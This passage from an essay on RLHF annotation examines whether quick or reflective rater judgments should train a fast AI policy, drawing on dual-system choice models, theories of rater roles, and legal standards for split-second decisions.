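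A developer doesn't have to be a utilitarian to use the two levels. Someone who thinks promises matter in themselves can also choose simple rules in advance, judging them by how well they protect promises as well as by their results. If Tinghög and colleagues are right that hurried people apply moral rules they worked out long ago, some snap labels already draw on a good deal of earlier reflection.

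### Answers made up when someone asks

These positions all assume that people already have a judgment to find. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that this is true for many labels, citing sixty years of research on surveys and choice. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers at one time were only weakly related to their answers later. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion, perhaps to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists have also found that people who choose A over B may give B the higher score when they rate each on a scale. They seem to construct a preference from whatever the question brings to mind.

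If raters construct their answers when asked, neither the quick answer nor the slow one is their real view, and the slow one may just be more elaborate. A developer would then need another reason to prefer slow labels, such as that slow raters notice more facts.

Ghafouri and colleagues expect some labels to reflect real preferences. This happens when raters understand the question in the same way, have stable views and can express them through the interface, as when one reply is plainly better than the other. Answers that raters construct on the spot can also carry some information. If a person chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can treat that as a weak preference for A. It would be a mistake to treat scores for a reply to "Hello" the same way, because there is nothing to prefer.

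Raters also sometimes disagree because they interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each could give the same answer every time, fast or slow. In the opening case, this might be why raters keep disagreeing about the blunt reply, and a clearer question would then help more than another five minutes of thought.

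A constructed judgment can have value. Jurors form their view of a defendant during the trial, and people still respect the verdict if the jurors heard the evidence and followed a fair procedure. On this view, a developer who can't find a settled preference should ask which way of constructing one is best, including what time limit to set.

### Two sets of wants, one choice

Even if people have settled preferences, their behaviour may not reveal them. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, models a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. The dieter's quick and reflective systems have different rewards.

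| | Donut | Kale smoothie |
|---|---|---|
| Quick system, *r*₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Reflective system, *r*₂ | −1 | 1 |

The quick system proposes its favourite action, *a*\*. The reflective system can overrule it, but pays for the self-control this takes. The person chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

*r*₂(*a*) − ψ(*r*₁(*a*\*) − *r*₁(*a*)),

where ψ is the cost of self-control. The donut is worth −1 and the smoothie 1 − ψ, so the person takes the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2. With a higher ψ, the person eats the donut although the reflective system would rather not.

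An observer who sees only this choice can't tell a person who wants donuts from a person who wants to stop eating them. Let *D*₂ be how much better the smoothie is for the reflective system, and let *D*₁ be how much more the quick system likes the donut, multiplied by ψ. Immediate choices depend only on the difference,

*N* = *D*₂ − *D*₁.

Even with endless observations, values of 2 and 3 look exactly like values of 0 and 1.

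Choices made in advance supply the missing information. In the model, both systems care less about rewards that arrive tomorrow, and the quick system discounts them more. If γ₁ and γ₂ are the shares of a reward's value that survive a day's delay, choices for tomorrow depend on

*L* = γ₂*D*₂ − γ₁*D*₁.

With two equations, the observer can solve for the reflective preference:

*D*₂ = (*L* − γ₁*N*) / (γ₂ − γ₁).

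Peysakhovich's simulations use γ₁ = 0.6 and γ₂ = 0.99. If ψ is 3, then *N* is −1 and *L* is 0.18, so the person eats the donut today but orders the smoothie for tomorrow. The formula correctly gives *D*₂ = 2. To use it, the observer has to know both discount rates and how strong both preferences are, and measuring that strength requires seeing many choices with some randomness in them. An observer who wrongly took γ₁ to be 0.8 would get about 5.2 instead of 2. If both systems discounted at the same rate, choices for tomorrow would add no information.

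Peysakhovich tested the inference on simulated people who walk around a grid with a donut and a smoothie. They detour around the donut to reach the smoothie, but eat the donut if they start close to it. A standard method, which assumes that each person has one fixed set of rewards, inferred that they liked donuts, so an assistant that relied on it would offer a donut to somebody who was trying to avoid them. A method that assumed two systems correctly inferred that only the quick one liked donuts, when given the true discount rates and the right account of how the systems interact. One version assumed that the quick system doesn't foresee being overruled later. When the simulated quick system did foresee it, that version made the same mistake as the standard method.

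Asking a chat assistant's users in advance how they want to be treated is like asking people to choose tomorrow's snack. A user who is panicking at midnight about a presentation may want to hear that it will be wonderful. If asked a week earlier how the assistant should treat them on such a night, the same user might have wanted honesty, and a thumbs-up given at midnight can't show that preference on its own.

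Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, separate the two systems without any delay, by changing how many options a person can choose from. In their model, the person deliberates with probability α and then always picks the best option. Otherwise the person chooses by quick appeal, and an option's chance is proportional to a weight *w*. The probability of choosing *x* is

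(1 − α) *w*(*x*) / *W* + α*B*(*x*),

where *W* is the total weight of the options on offer, and *B*(*x*) is 1 if *x* is the best of them and 0 otherwise.

Suppose α is 0.2 and there are four replies. The best one is plain and has a weight of 0.1, while the other three are more eye-catching and have weights of 0.3 each. The plain reply loses every two-way comparison, with 40% of the choices. It also comes last in every set of three that includes it, with 31% against 34% for each rival. A developer who relied on these results would rank it last, even though people choose it whenever they think about the choice.

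Changes in the ratios are evidence of deliberation. If people chose by quick appeal alone, adding a third option would not change the ratio of choices between the first two. Deliberation gives the best option the same bonus, α, however many rivals it has, so its ratio to any rival rises when another option is added. Here it rises from 0.67 to 0.92. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that choices from all the pairs and triples are enough to recover α, the weights and the deliberate ranking, which can then be used to predict choices from larger sets. When all four replies are offered, the plain one is predicted to come first, with 28% of choices against 24% for each of the others.

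Researchers can seldom do this calculation with RLHF data. They would need roughly 800 choices from each set for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 0.67 to 0.92, but most projects collect only one label for each comparison. The basic model also assumes that deliberation never goes wrong and that people are as likely to deliberate over two options as over three.

Neither model can be used to prove that a policy should follow the reflective preference. Peysakhovich assumes that this preference represents the person's true interests, and Masatlioglu and Vu use deliberate choice as their standard of rationality. If a person's quick reaction were wiser, the same mathematics would separate the two preferences just as well, but the developer would have to follow the quick one.

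### Why a rater's answer counts

How long raters should take depends partly on why their judgments are used. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can stand in for the designers, answering as the designers would if they had time to label everything. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, as a representative group of the public whose decisions give the company reason to act even when it disagrees. Coyne doesn't discuss rating time, but each role has implications for it.

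| Role | What makes a label good | Time a rater should take |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | It matches the designers' judgment | Until more time stops improving the match |
| Evidence about facts | It is true | Long enough to check |
| Evidence about a community | It reflects what members of the community think | About as long as they would take themselves |
| Authority | It comes from a fair, representative process | Long enough for an informed decision, with the same opportunity for everyone |

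The InstructGPT paper says that its researchers were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants for rating work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In such a project, a rater whose judgment after ten seconds already matches the researchers' has no reason to spend a minute. But a rater checking a medicine's dose should look it up, however long that takes.

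Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards. If most people will read a chatbot's joke once and react, a rater's quick reaction may be better evidence of how they will feel than the same rater's view after an hour of analysis. The later view would be more useful if the developer wanted to know what the community would think after a public debate.

Treating raters' answers as authoritative suits questions on which reasonable people keep disagreeing, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. Coyne compares the raters to a small legislature. A developer can offer them time, information and discussion, but should not discard the answers of those who decide quickly, just as an election official may not discard the votes of people who spent ten seconds in the booth.

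A project that mixes these roles can defeat its own purpose, for example by recruiting a representative public and then removing everyone who disagrees with the designers. Coyne recommends separate labels for separate qualities, each with its own raters and instructions. In the opening case, designers could decide the assistant's tone, experts could check whether one practice run and a rest is good advice, and ordinary users could report whether the blunt reply hurts. A rater given one minute to pick the "better" reply has to do all three jobs at once.

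Coyne also warns that a company may appear to hand responsibility to its raters while keeping control of the results. Lin's argument supports this concern, because a developer who chose the raters, the question and the time limit had plenty of time to think about all three.

### How courts judge split-second acts

Courts regularly take months to judge what someone did in a second. *Graham v. Connor* began when Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, hurried into a shop for orange juice and hurried out when he saw a long queue. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was in, and Graham was hurt in the encounter that followed. In 1989, the US Supreme Court held that judges must assess police force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and must allow for the split-second decisions officers often have to make.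 The standard is still objective, so an officer's good intentions don't excuse unreasonable force.

Civil courts have a similar rule for accidents, the sudden-emergency doctrine. A driver who meets an unexpected danger only has to act as a reasonable person would in the same emergency, even if a calmer person would have responded better. Drivers who carelessly caused the emergency can't rely on the doctrine. Some American states no longer give juries a separate instruction about emergencies, because the ordinary test of reasonable care already takes the circumstances into account.

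These rules make allowances for the officer and the driver because they lacked information and had no time to think. A fast policy may also lack information, so it makes sense to judge an assistant's reply by what the assistant could have known, whatever the user turned out to need. The allowance for time is harder to justify, because the developer had months to think about how the policy should act.

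The Supreme Court considered a question close to this second point in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). An officer had shot a driver about two seconds after stepping onto the sill of a moving car, and the lower courts had considered only the moment of danger. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that judges must also look at what led up to that moment. It didn't decide how much it matters if officers create the danger themselves. None of these cases concerns AI, but a similar approach would examine the months when the developer chose the labels and the deadline, as well as the second in which the policy acted.

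### Labelling for a policy in a hurry

A developer can put much of this into the instructions for raters, starting with a description of the policy being trained. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, but the trained car may go over the edge if it drives imperfectly.

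They tested this in simulation with an agent that crosses a grid with deadly cliffs and makes some of its moves at random. When half of the moves were random, the agent scored −7.4 if the simulated rater knew this and −8.5 if the rater assumed perfect control. When no moves were random, it scored 7.9 with a rater who knew that and 3.5 with one who expected half to be random. But with 10% random moves, the agent did better when the rater assumed perfect control (3.1 against 1.5).

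Dandekar and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people compared pairs of driving videos. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well and others watched it drift across lanes and crash. Those who saw the crashes preferred the cautious driving more often than those who saw the car drive well (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed reliably from participants who watched no such video. The analysis included only 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

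So raters' beliefs about a policy can change their labels. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the policy's limits directly, but didn't test this. In the opening case, raters might be told that the assistant has one second to reply, can't see earlier conversations and can pass the user to a slower model. Such labels could go out of date, because labels that favour simple replies for a weak assistant may hold back a stronger one. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing raters the current policy's behaviour from time to time during training.

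Raters also need a fair way to score deferral. They could judge a clarifying question before they learn how the user answered it, just as courts have a rule against hindsight. They should also rate how much better or worse deferring is than the alternatives, because a safe deferral can tie with a gamble when raters only rank the options. The support for this comes from calculations such as the two-case example and Christiano's bridge, not from experiments in which human raters scored deferrals in different ways.

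Fast and slow answers from the same person would show where reflection changes the label. Owain Evans and colleagues collected such answers for estimates and political claims, and Bago and De Neys did so for moral dilemmas, but neither team used them to train an assistant. A developer could pay for slow labels only for the kinds of conversation in which people often change their minds. Some raters should give only a slow answer, in case giving a quick one first influences it. Others should answer twice at the same speed, to check that they have a firm view. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions for this reason, and also asking them in different words.

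Coyne's roles can help decide between the two answers when they differ. The policy should usually follow the slow answer on a question of fact, but it might follow the quick one on how a joke comes across. If the raters have authority, the developer should ask them which of their answers they stand by.

Finally, people can rate rules as well as single replies, as Hare's view suggests. Developers already train models on written rules. Anthropic's researchers picked the principles for *Constitutional AI* themselves. Coyne describes a later version, Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative outside group chose them. These projects show that a model can learn from rules people had time to discuss, but not whether a fast policy learns more from people's judgments of rules than from their judgments of replies.

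A developer could ask the same raters to judge both a general rule and individual conversations. The raters might first approve a rule such as "if a message could come from someone in danger, ask one short question before giving advice", and later judge fifty conversations one by one without seeing the rule. If they reject the question in ten of the fifty, either the rule is too broad or the raters have forgotten that the assistant can't see, as they can, that those ten users were safe.
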